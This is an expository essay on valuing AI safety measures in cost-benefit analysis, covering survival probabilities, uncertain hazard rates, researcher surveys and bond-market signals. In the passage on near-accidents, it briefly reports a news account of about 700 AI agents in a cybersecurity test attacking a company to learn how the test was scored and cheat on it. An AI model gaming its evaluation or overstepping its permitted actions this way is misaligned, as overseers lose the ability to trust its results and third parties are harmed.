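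One likely cause is that protection against extinction benefits every country, whoever pays for it, a point that the forum post *existential risk and growth deep dive 3* makes about the 2020 draft. Suppose the world consists of twenty equal countries, each of which causes a twentieth of the hazard and cares only about its own citizens. Each then values its own safety measures at a twentieth of their worth to the world. In the simulation, safety spending then starts around 2160 instead of 2049, the hazard peaks at about 1.6% a year, and the chance of lasting survival drops from 65% to about 2%. A ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.02 percentage points, while cooperation would raise it by more than 60.

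Rivalry between countries could be more dangerous than neglect of safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, one commenter objected that fear of being conquered can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. If wealth never led to more safety, the hazard in the simulation would keep rising by 2% a year. Civilization would then have an even chance of lasting about 130 years, compared with about 640 years if technology stopped. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that the danger depends on market structure and institutions as well as technical factors.

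Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that growth helps even if today's policy is not optimal, as long as governments eventually balance consumption against safety. Slowing down lowers the total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of growth.

Faster growth makes people safer if greater wealth brings better policy, but it can make them less safe if the timing of better policy doesn't depend on growth. Suppose governments begin to follow the best policy only in 2099, because institutions take that long to develop whatever the state of technology. Lasting survival is then about 60% likely. The ten-year jump in 2024 lowers that chance by almost 2 percentage points, because people live with more dangerous technology for 75 years before governments respond.

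### When safety and danger advance at different speeds

The case for acceleration applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample in which dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)^n, while safety improves with time alone and divides the hazard by (1 + t)². If n is 0.5, the accumulated hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. Slowing technology to n = 0.25 raises the chance to 26%, and speeding it up to n = 1 or more makes extinction certain.

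*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models AI development with a similar mechanism. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. Operating an AI model creates state risk and building a stronger one creates transition risk, but safety knowledge reduces both. Delay helps because the laboratory can use the time to learn about safety. Without that learning, delay would only add months of state risk.

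In Gan's main policy, the laboratory first devotes all its computing power to safety and then repeats the original development schedule. Since its computing power quadruples every year, a laboratory that starts a year late can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, leaving more for safety research. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

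Those figures rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. The 8% applies when research is just productive enough for the laboratory to meet both a limit on monthly risk and a maximum delay of a year under this policy.

Gan's result is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. They write that speeding up a risky technology ahead of the safeguards against it does not necessarily lower risk, and they favour well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow general progress. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also suggests that prioritising protective technologies for a few years could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

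### The 2020 draft and its critics

Many published criticisms concern a different model, from an early draft that Aschenbrenner wrote alone. In that model, researchers work on either consumption technology or safety technology, and population growth drives progress in both. As people get richer, society moves more of its researchers into safety, and here too the risk rises and then falls. Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe might still be unavoidable if a larger economy is much more dangerous and returns to research diminish quickly.

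Thorstad objected that consumption drives the risk in that draft, whereas the dangers that worry pessimists most come from technology. A society could stop increasing its consumption and still learn how to make a deadlier virus. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model withstands this criticism. In it, better technology directly raises the hazard unless society gives up a larger share of its potential consumption.

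The reply is only partly convincing. Because β is greater than α, people who hold consumption constant still become safer as technology advances if they put the gains into protection. This is plausible when the danger comes from a factory or a product that a government can ban or make safer, but less so when a few people with modest means could use the knowledge itself to kill everyone. Other people's restraint would not stop them, so the money saved would have to buy a defence that works.

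## What if nobody knows how large the hazard is or how long it will last?

The planners in these models know the hazard, or at least the formula that produces it, but nobody knows either for AI. A planner who is unsure might average the hazards she considers possible and use the result as h in u/(ρ + h). If the true hazard is lasting, she will undervalue the future, sometimes by a large factor.

Suppose u is 1, ρ is 0.1%, and a permanent hazard is equally likely to be 2% or 0.01% a year. At 2%, the future is worth 1/0.021, or about 48 years of present wellbeing. At 0.01%, it is worth 1/0.0011, or about 909 years. The planner doesn't know which hazard she faces, so the future is worth the average of the two values, about 478 years. Using the average hazard, 1.005%, would give only about 90 years.

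### Why distant survivors live in safer worlds

The two answers differ because people in the far future, if there are any, almost certainly live in the low-hazard world. The chance of survival to date t is the average of the chances in each world:

S(t) = ½e^(−0.02t) + ½e^(−0.0001t)

| Years from now | Chance of survival | Chance of survival at the average hazard | Chance that survivors are in the high-hazard world | Effective hazard per year |
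|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 68% | 61% | 27% | 0.55% |
| 100 | 56% | 37% | 12% | 0.25% |
| 200 | 50% | 13% | 2% | 0.05% |
| 500 | 48% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.01% |

The effective hazard at a given date is the average of the two hazards, weighted by how likely each world is if people survive to that date. It falls over time because the high-hazard futures end first, so the planner's discount rate for wellbeing falls from about 1.1% a year to 0.11%, even though the hazard in each world stays constant. The possibility of the high-hazard world reduces the weight she gives the long-run future by about half, but that reduction does not keep compounding.

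Weitzman (1998) proved this result for interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. Nobody knows what return capital will earn in later centuries, so he supposed several possible rates r, each with its own probability. A dollar t years from now is then worth the average of the discount factors e^(−rt), not the factor at the average rate, and the effective rate declines towards the lowest possible one. If each possible rate is constant, the speed of the decline equals the variance of the rates, calculated with weights that shift towards the low rates as time passes. Weitzman credits Gollier with similar conclusions from a different model and notes that Azfar had made essentially the same argument earlier. Britain and France have adopted declining discount rates, according to Freeman, Groom and Pizer.

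The argument has a difficulty when it is applied to interest rates. Gollier pointed out in 2004 that if planners compare projects by expected value at a future date instead of today, the effective interest rate rises towards the highest possible one. Economists argued about this for years, and most now accept something close to Weitzman's conclusion. The difficulty does not arise with hazards, because the average of e^(−ht) over the possible hazards is the probability that people will exist at date t.

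In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998), Sozou worked with hazards directly. He wanted to explain why people in experiments discount short delays more steeply than long ones, and considered a reward that might never arrive. As the blog post *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) explains, he gave the unknown hazard an exponential distribution, which makes small hazards the most likely and large ones increasingly rare. If k is the average hazard, the expected chance of survival is

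S(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

With k at 1%, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 9%, compared with 0.005% if the hazard is known to be 1%. At ρ = 0.1%, the future is worth about 201 years instead of 91.

A falling effective hazard does not make generations disagree, unlike the falling rate of time preference in Karp and Tsur's climate model. Today's planner applies an effective hazard of 0.25% to the years around 2126. Anyone alive in 2126 will have learned from a century of survival that the low-hazard world is more likely, so they will start from the same 0.25%.

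### When the average hazard is good enough

The gap between 478 and 90 depends on the hazard staying the same. If the hazard were redrawn at random every year as either 2% or 0.01%, V would be about 91, because every long future would contain a similar mix of dangerous and safe years. If it switched between the two levels once a century on average, V would be 127, and if it switched once every thousand years, 289. Weitzman similarly notes that if low interest rates persist for a very long time but not forever, his result holds for later centuries but fails for later millennia. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), which measures the effect using two centuries of American interest rates, also requires the uncertainty to persist.

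For a single gamble, only the average probability matters. A planner who thinks p is equally likely to be 2% or 18% should value the future as if p were 10%, provided the value of surviving is the same in both cases.

A high ρ also shrinks the difference. With ρ at 1%, V is about 66 in the two-world example and 50 with the average hazard.

At the other extreme, a planner with ρ = 0 finds that her answer depends almost entirely on the lowest hazard she considers possible. If the low hazard is 0.01%, V is about 5,000 years. If it is 0.001%, V is about 50,000 years, and under Sozou's distribution V is infinite, because hazards arbitrarily close to zero are possible. Weitzman found a related problem with climate damage in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*. If the rate of pure time preference has even a tiny probability of being near zero, the expected discounted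 loss approaches infinity. No evidence can distinguish a permanent hazard of 0.01% from one of 0.001%, so a patient planner should not put much trust in her estimate of V. At ρ = 0.1%, reducing the low hazard from 0.01% to 0.001% raises V only from 478 to 519 years.

### Changing the odds between futures

Safety policy can lower the yearly hazard, and it can also make a low-hazard future more likely. In the two-world example, moving one percentage point of probability from the high-hazard world to the low-hazard one adds 1% of the difference between 909 and 48, or about 8.6 years of present wellbeing.

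That is a lot compared with the usual kind of protection. Halving the hazard in both worlds for 20 years gains only about 4.7 years, because most of the catastrophes it prevents would have happened in the high-hazard world, where the people it saves still face a hazard of 2% a year when the protection ends. Permanently halving the hazard in both worlds gains 43 years, as much as moving five percentage points.

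The measures that might change the odds are those with lasting results, such as finding a dependable alignment method before companies give AI systems powers they cannot take back, or agreeing on arms control that later governments would find hard to undo. But someone has to show that a measure changes the odds at all, and a change of one percentage point is far too small for present forecasting methods to detect.

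The gain also requires a change in the world, not just in the planner's beliefs. An encouraging experiment may persuade her that the low-hazard world is more likely, but she already allowed for the chances of good and bad news when she calculated 478.

### How high do researchers think the risk is?

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

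AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, about 10% responded, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. On the same question, the median doubled to 10%, but the mean rose only to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its sample.

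The wording of a question can change such answers a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of framing and selection effects in expert surveys. In the 2024 survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098.

Who is asked can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, asked nearly the same question before the discussion began, gave extinction a mean probability of 50.5%. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*,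 three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put it at 60–80%, others thought it low, and some said that nobody knows enough to give a number. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, though a catastrophe need not mean extinction.

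Kauk also asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. This agreement adds almost no evidence because, as Kauk points out, the models have probably learned from the published surveys.

These probabilities are hard to use as hazards. The AI Impacts question includes disempowerment, which people may survive with lives worth living, whereas the formulas assume extinction. Each answer also depends on the safety efforts the respondent expects, but a planner deciding how much to spend needs to know the risk with and without the spending.

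V depends on the spread of risk estimates as well as their mean. Suppose one expert puts the risk by 2100 at 1% and another at 35%, each expects the hazard to continue at a constant rate, and the planner trusts them equally. Their average estimate is 18%, close to the survey mean. At ρ = 0.1%, a permanent hazard that produces an 18% risk by 2100 gives V of about 272, but calculating V separately for each expert and averaging the results gives about 514.

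### What a single probability leaves out

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade was above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper's summary gives the period as "this decade", which would more than double the annual hazard. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other personal estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would not make sense because they cover different periods and depend on different conditions.

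Even an estimate with a clear date leaves open how long the hazard will last, which matters most. If the chance of extinction by 2100 is 10%, the cause could be a single gamble in the next few years or a permanent hazard of about 0.14% a year. With u = 1, ρ = 0.1% and no other dangers, an immediate gamble makes the future worth 900 years of wellbeing, and removing the danger adds 100. A permanent hazard makes the future worth about 413 years, and removing the danger adds 587. But a measure that gives complete protection for only ten years adds 100 years if the danger is an immediate gamble and just 6 if it is a permanent hazard.

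Forecasts for several dates help estimate how large the hazard is and how long it will last. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's forecasts, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026, of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Assuming slow AI progress until 2030, the median expert gave this a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The table converts these into average hazards, counting each date as the end of the year.

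| Period | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% a year | 0.22% a year |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% | 0.11% |

With rapid progress, the hazard stays about the same until 2050 and then halves. Half of the century's risk therefore comes after 2050, which does not fit the view that everything depends on one transition in the next few years. The table is only a rough guide because the medians for different dates may come from different people and most answers are round numbers.

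A forecast hazard can fall over time because the danger really declines, as in a time of perils, or because the danger is constant but unknown, as in the two-world example. One planner might know that her hazard will follow the effective hazard in the two-world table, starting at 1% a year and falling to 0.01%, while a second doesn't know which of the two worlds she lives in. Both have the same chance of surviving to any given date, so both value the future at 478 years. But halving the hazard for 20 years is worth about 44.5 years to the first planner and only 4.7 to the second, because everyone the measure saves in the first case goes on to a safer future, while most of those it saves in the second remain in a world where the hazard is 2%.

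Forecasting groups could separate these possibilities by asking, for example:

- What is the chance of extinction by 2030, 2050, 2100 and 2200?
- If people have lived alongside AI more capable than themselves for fifty years, what is the chance of extinction in the next fifty?
- If AI would have caused extinction before 2050 but a safety measure prevented it, what is the chance of extinction in the following fifty years?
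- How would these answers change if governments and companies spent ten times as much on safety?

The answer to the question about a prevented extinction depends on whether the danger is declining or is unknown but constant. If it declines for everybody, people who narrowly escape should be fairly safe afterwards. If it is constant, the near-disaster suggests that they live in a dangerous world.

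### What survival so far teaches

In the two-world example, one year of survival lowers the chance of the high-hazard world only from 50% to 49.5%. Lowering it to 10% takes about 110 years of survival. If the hazard is really 2%, humanity has an 89% chance of going extinct in that time.

A long record of survival can be informative if the danger has been present throughout, as natural hazards have. The years since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power, provide some evidence about the hazard from nuclear weapons. If that hazard were 2% a year, the chance of surviving from then until 2026 would have been 21%. Someone who initially thought annual hazards of 2% and 0.01% equally likely should therefore now give the 2% figure a probability of about 18%.

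People can infer little from their survival so far about the risk from an AI that can overpower humanity, because they have not yet lived with one. If each new generation of AI brings a separate danger, the record of survival starts again with each one, and the effective hazard will not fall as it does in the two-world table.

The record of human survival is also subject to a selection effect, because people can only observe a past in which humanity survived, whether the hazard was high or low. Some philosophers therefore give that record less weight as evidence about the hazard. Others treat it like any other evidence, arguing that a low hazard made it much more likely that anyone would be here to observe it. This dispute is about how to interpret the past, and today's chance that people will exist in 2126 is still the average chance of survival across the possible hazards.

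In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that predictions of extinction cannot be scientific unless someone could prove them wrong. Survival is indeed a weak test of such predictions. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years also gives survival a 90% chance, so survival would barely count against her estimate, and if extinction did happen, nobody would be left to confirm it. A planner still has to act on some estimate of the hazard, because leaving it out is the same as setting it to zero.

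Smaller events can test the reasoning behind a forecast much sooner. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, there would be an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. Near-accidents are also informative. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it. If such an incident is twice as likely in the high-hazard world as in the low-hazard one, it raises the chance of the high-hazard world from 50% to 67% and lowers V from 478 to about 335. Cancelling that change would take about 35 years of survival. The factor of two is an illustration, and people who disagree about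 AI risk will disagree about it too.

Learning whether the hazard is high or low is valuable if the answer would change what we do. Suppose a safety measure requires a single sacrifice worth 25 years of present wellbeing. In the high-hazard world it permanently halves the hazard, which gains 43 years, and in the low-hazard world it does nothing. A planner who thinks the two worlds are equally likely expects to gain about 21.6 years, so she rejects the measure. If research could tell her the true hazard first, she would adopt the measure only where it works and expect a net gain of about 9 years. She should be willing to give up almost that much for the research, provided it gives her an answer before the danger arrives.

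## How should a cost-benefit analysis of an AI safety measure handle the hazard?

An official appraising a safety measure should keep delay and extinction apart. She discounts future wellbeing at ρ for delay alone, and accounts for extinction through the survival probability, which she works out once with the measure and once without it:

1. Write down the hazard in each future year if the government does nothing, and again if it adopts the measure. Include dangers other than AI in both lists.
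2. Add up the hazards to each date t and compute the two survival probabilities, S₀(t) without the measure and S₁(t) with it.
3. Write down flow utility in both cases, u₀(t) and u₁(t). The costs of the measure and any ordinary benefits go into u₁.
4. Multiply each year's wellbeing by its survival probability and by e^(−ρt), add up the years, and subtract the total without the measure from the total with it.
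5. Divide the difference by today's marginal utility, u′(c), to turn it into consumption.

If she doesn't know the hazard, she repeats the calculation for each path she thinks possible and averages the totals, not the hazards.

Most public projects don't need any of this. Before discounting for delay, the gain at date t is

S₁u₁ − S₀u₀ = S₀(u₁ − u₀) + (S₁ − S₀)u₁

A railway makes people better off but doesn't change their chance of survival, so S₁ equals S₀ and the last term is zero. The official only has to weight u₁ − u₀ by e^(−ρt)S₀(t), which equals e^(−(ρ+h)t) when the hazard is constant. A finance ministry can therefore publish one value of ρ + h for every department to use.

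For a safety measure, the last term is usually the main benefit. A published rate contains only one hazard, so an analysis that uses it assumes the same chance of survival with or without the measure.

A large enough change in the hazard should also change the published rate. If ρ is 2% and h is 0.1%, a railway that permanently adds 1% of today's consumption to everyone's wellbeing is worth 0.476 years of consumption, or 0.5 years if safety policy removes the hazard.

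### A worked example

Suppose that consumption stays constant and a year of life is worth five years' consumption, so u is 5. With ρ at 2% and h at 0.1%, the future is worth

V = 5/(0.02 + 0.001) ≈ 238 years' consumption

If the hazard is 0.1%, V is 238, so a measure that cuts the hazard by 1 in 10,000 for one year, to 0.09%, is worth 0.0001 × 238, or about 2.4% of that year's consumption. If the hazard is 1%, V is 167 and the same cut is worth about 1.7%. Both figures assume the whole reduction happens at the start of the year, and spreading it over the year lowers them slightly. Consumption per person in the United States was about $56,000 in 2023, according to Jones, so the cut would be worth about $1,300 per person at the 0.1% hazard and $930 at the 1% hazard.

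The value of five years' consumption for each year of life comes from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Jones values a life at 180 years' consumption, and his typical person has 40 years left, which gives 4.5 years' consumption per year of life if all 40 years count equally. If people discount their own later years at 1%, each undiscounted year must be worth about 5.5 years' consumption for the same total, and at 2% about 6.5. Five is a round number within this range, and the value of the safety measure rises or falls in proportion to it.

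Economic growth matters less here. If consumption grew by 2% a year and the hazard were 0.1%, the cut would be worth 2.6% of this year's consumption with η at 2, and 2.8% with η at 1.

Writing out the survival probabilities helps when a measure lasts several years. Suppose independent testing of advanced AI systems cuts the hazard from 0.1% to 0.05% for ten years, after which it returns to 0.1%.

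| Years from now | Survival without testing | Survival with testing | Weight for delay at ρ = 2% | Gain per year, as a share of a year's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.00% | 99.50% | 0.82 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 95.12% | 95.60% | 0.37 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90.48% | 90.94% | 0.14 | 0.3% |
| 200 | 81.87% | 82.28% | 0.02 | 0.04% |

Over all future years, the gains add up to about 1.08 years' consumption, of which only 0.11 arises during the ten years of testing. The rest comes from people who live later because civilization survived that decade, so an appraisal that stopped when the programme ended would miss nine-tenths of the benefit.

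If the government pays for the testing year by year, the programme breaks even when each year's cost equals 0.0005 × 238, or 0.119 years' consumption. This slightly overstates the share of consumption people should be willing to give up, because dividing by today's marginal utility values every pound the same as the first one given up, when each further pound lost reduces welfare by more. With η at 2, the limit is 10.6% of consumption rather than 11.9%. For sacrifices of 1% or less, the difference is too small to matter.

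### Counting extinction twice

The procedure works only if ρ contains no extinction risk. An analyst can ensure this by taking ρ from a moral argument, but not by estimating it from interest rates, because investors may already have allowed for the risk of extinction.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, explain how this works. People who expect extinction have less reason to save. Borrowers must then offer more to attract savings, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) rises. In the Ramsey formula, the danger appears as a higher rate of time preference. With pure time preference and the hazard separated, the interest rate r is

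r = ρ + h + ηg

where h is the hazard that investors expect.

Suppose that ρ and h are both 0.5%, ηg is 1%, and investors know these values. The interest rate is then 2%. An analyst subtracts 1% for growth, takes the remaining 1% to be pure time preference, and adds 0.5% for extinction. The table shows the results when she appraises a measure that would permanently remove the hazard, with u set to 5.

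| | Hazard counted once | Hazard counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate for wellbeing | 1% | 1.5% |
| V without the measure | 500 | 333 |
| V with the measure | 1,000 | 500 |
| Gain from the measure | 500 | 167 |

She finds only a third of the benefit. Her starting value is too low, and after the measure, half of her discount rate still allows for a danger that no longer exists.

To avoid this, she should subtract the hazard that investors expect, even if she thinks they are wrong. If she believes the hazard is 0.5% but investors ignore it, the interest rate includes no allowance for extinction, so she has nothing to subtract. Investors may also be impatient because they might die themselves, and a social discount rate should not include that risk.

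Official discount rates can cause the same problem. For example, nobody could tell how much extinction risk to remove from the British rate's allowance for catastrophe before adding an estimate for AI.

### Do interest rates reveal the hazard?

If investors' beliefs about extinction affect interest rates, an official might try to infer those beliefs from the bond market. Chow and colleagues propose using real interest rates to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Rates should rise whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone, because either expectation gives them less reason to save. With ρ at 1% and η at 1, an increase in expected growth from 1% to 30% would raise the real interest rate from 2% to 31%. If investors instead expected growth to stay at 1% but saw a 10% yearly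 chance of extinction, the rate would rise to 12%.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts for 89 countries, and found that real rates were higher when people expected faster growth. For the link between interest rates and the risk of death, which is more robust in theory, they rely on a review of earlier studies. The prospect of extinction would raise interest rates even if people cared only about how much they consume relative to others, or if new products kept extra spending as valuable as ever. Growth would not raise rates in either case.

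In a January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses, among other topics, why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had still not shown up in interest rates.

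More recently, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

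In a simple model, a fall in yields can mean that investors expect slower growth or see less chance of an extreme event. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, lower the yearly chance of an extreme event by 0.098 percentage points, or do some of both. The extreme event could be extinction or a world so abundant that money no longer matters, since a bond's payout would be worthless to its owner in either case.

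These numbers are hard to believe as a measure of h. Over 30 releases, the yearly chance would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. Investors would have had to put it at 2.93% or more in 2022, and then lower their estimate each time AI advanced faster than expected. Andrews and Farboodi also find direct evidence of another cause. A change in the chance of an event that makes all bonds worthless should affect ordinary and inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity equally, but at long maturities the price of ordinary bonds rose relative to inflation-linked ones.

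They list several other explanations. AI may shift wealth from people who buy safe bonds to people who own shares, enrich people who save most of what they gain, or make the American government more likely to repay its debts. Interest rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to extinction. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which households that are richer when transformative AI arrives will control more of the AI's labour. Households compete for wealth before then, which substantially raises interest rates. Maresca has since built a model in which AI progress lowers the safe rate.

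An official therefore can't subtract a known h from the market rate. She can choose ρ directly, state that it excludes extinction, and show the result for several values. If her rules require a market-based rate, she should show how the answer changes if that rate already includes an allowance for extinction.

### Catastrophes with survivors

The calculation so far sets wellbeing after the catastrophe to zero, but an AI catastrophe might leave survivors. They might recover, or they might never be able to develop a civilization again, which *The Economics of p(doom)* counts as an existential risk.

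Let ψ be the value, at the moment of the catastrophe, of everything that comes after it. The planner then loses V − ψ instead of V, and the equation for a constant hazard becomes

ρV = u − h(V − ψ)

which gives

V = (u + hψ)/(ρ + h)

If a catastrophe would leave a future with some positive value ψ, the future is worth more today than it would be under a threat of extinction. But a small cut Δ in this year's hazard is worth less, because it adds only Δ(V − ψ), where V is the value of the future if no catastrophe happens this year.

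If survivors live forever at a wellbeing of w per year with no further danger, ψ is w/ρ. Substituting this into the formula gives

V − ψ = (u − w)/(ρ + h)

so survivors who keep a fifth of today's wellbeing reduce the value of prevention by a fifth. The table shows what it is worth to cut the hazard by 1 in 10,000 for one year, as a share of that year's consumption. It assumes a hazard of 0.1% and a u of 5.

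| After the catastrophe | ρ = 2% | ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is alive | 2.4% | 25% |
| Survivors have a wellbeing of 1 forever | 1.9% | 20% |
| Survivors have a wellbeing of 1 for 50 years, then recover fully | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Survivors have a wellbeing of −1 forever | 2.9% | 30% |

(In the case of recovery, civilization faces the old hazard again after the 50 years but no other catastrophe during them.)

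At ρ = 2%, preventing extinction is worth about twice as much as preventing a disaster from which people recover in 50 years. At ρ = 0.1%, it is worth 13 times as much, because nearly all the value comes after the recovery. A patient government therefore needs to know whether an AI disaster would be permanent, and surveys that ask about extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question don't provide enough information. If both extinction and a recoverable disaster are possible, ψ is the average of the values of preventing them, weighted by how likely each is once a catastrophe has happened.

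The bottom row describes a future worse than extinction, such as a permanent and cruel tyranny. In that case ψ is negative, so prevention is worth more than V.

If some people would survive the catastrophe, the official should also treat other projects differently. The hazard belongs in a project's discount rate only if the catastrophe would end the project's benefits. Suppose a store of seeds and technical manuals gave people the same extra wellbeing before and after a disaster. The official should then discount its benefits at ρ alone, and should give them even more weight if survivors needed the store more than people do today.

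### What officials have said so far

The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* is a lecture the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh gave at the University of Tasmania in May 2026. Leigh writes social welfare as the sum of future wellbeing, weighted by one factor that discounts for delay and another that equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. Averaged over the possible dates of extinction, the second factor is the survival probability, so his formula matches the procedure above.

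Governments usually judge a technology by its effect on jobs and growth. For technologies that could end humanity, Leigh wants them to also ask, "what does the new technology do to the hazard rate?" In his account, the risk depends on the balance between dangerous capability and defensive capacity. For AI, dangerous capability includes more autonomous models and faster AI-assisted research, while defensive capacity includes alignment work, testing, and institutions willing to delay a release. He also proposes treating such protection as "survival capital" that a country builds through investment, as it does with roads or education.

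Leigh objects to discounting future generations at the 3% to 5% that economists often use. At 5%, he points out, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all eight billion people alive today. Rates that high usually include the growth term ηg, which applies to money, not lives. If an official mistakenly discounted wellbeing at 5% in the worked example, the cut in the hazard would seem to be worth 1.0% of consumption instead of 2.4%. Removing ηg only partly answers Leigh's objection, because at the example's ρ of 2%, one life today still counts for as much as 22,000 lives in 500 years.

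He also says that a society which doubles its GDP and its extinction risk "has made a much less impressive bargain than the national accounts suggest". The procedure can show when the bargain is bad. Suppose consumption and the hazard both double permanently and η is 2, so u rises from 5 to 5.5.

| | V before | V after |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 2%, hazard rises from 0.1% to 0.2% | 238 | 250 |
| ρ = 2%, hazard rises from 1% to 2% | 167 | 138 |
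| ρ = 0.1%, hazard rises from 0.1% to 0.2% | 2,500 | 1,833 |

A society should accept the bargain if it is impatient and starts with a low hazard, but refuse it if it is patient or already in serious danger.

The lecture is a call for economists and governments to take extinction seriously. It doesn't set a value for ρ or explain how an official should estimate a policy's effect on the hazard. It also relies on Jones's spending percentages, which are too high if his model leaves out most of the cost, as it appears to.

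Pandemic policy offers a small precedent for putting numbers into such a calculation. In *Existential Risk and Pandemic Preparedness Spending*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of New South Wales, Houlden (2021) took an existing cost-benefit analysis of a pandemic prevention programme and added a discount factor that depends on the programme's effect on extinction risk. This reduced the effectiveness the programme needed to break even by at least half. In a separate model of all pandemics, including extinction raised the amount society would pay for prevention by only 6% to 10% under Houlden's best guesses. He calls this a numerical experiment because the results depend heavily on subjective choices, such as η and the share of extinction risk that a programme can remove.

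AI safety measures can also have ordinary benefits. Better security at an AI company might prevent costly cyberattacks as well as extinction, and the savings from avoiding those attacks enter the calculation through u₁. If these savings alone cover the measure's cost, the official can approve it even if people disagree about the hazard.

If they don't, she can look for the break-even point, as Houlden did. In the worked example with a 0.1% hazard, a measure that costs 0.1% of one year's consumption breaks even if it lowers that year's hazard by about 4 in a million. A measure that costs 5% has to lower it by about 2 in 10,000, a fifth of the hazard. She may be able to reject the expensive measure because nobody can explain how it would remove so much of the hazard. But no test could detect a change of 4 in a million, so the break-even point does little to help her choose between cheap measures.
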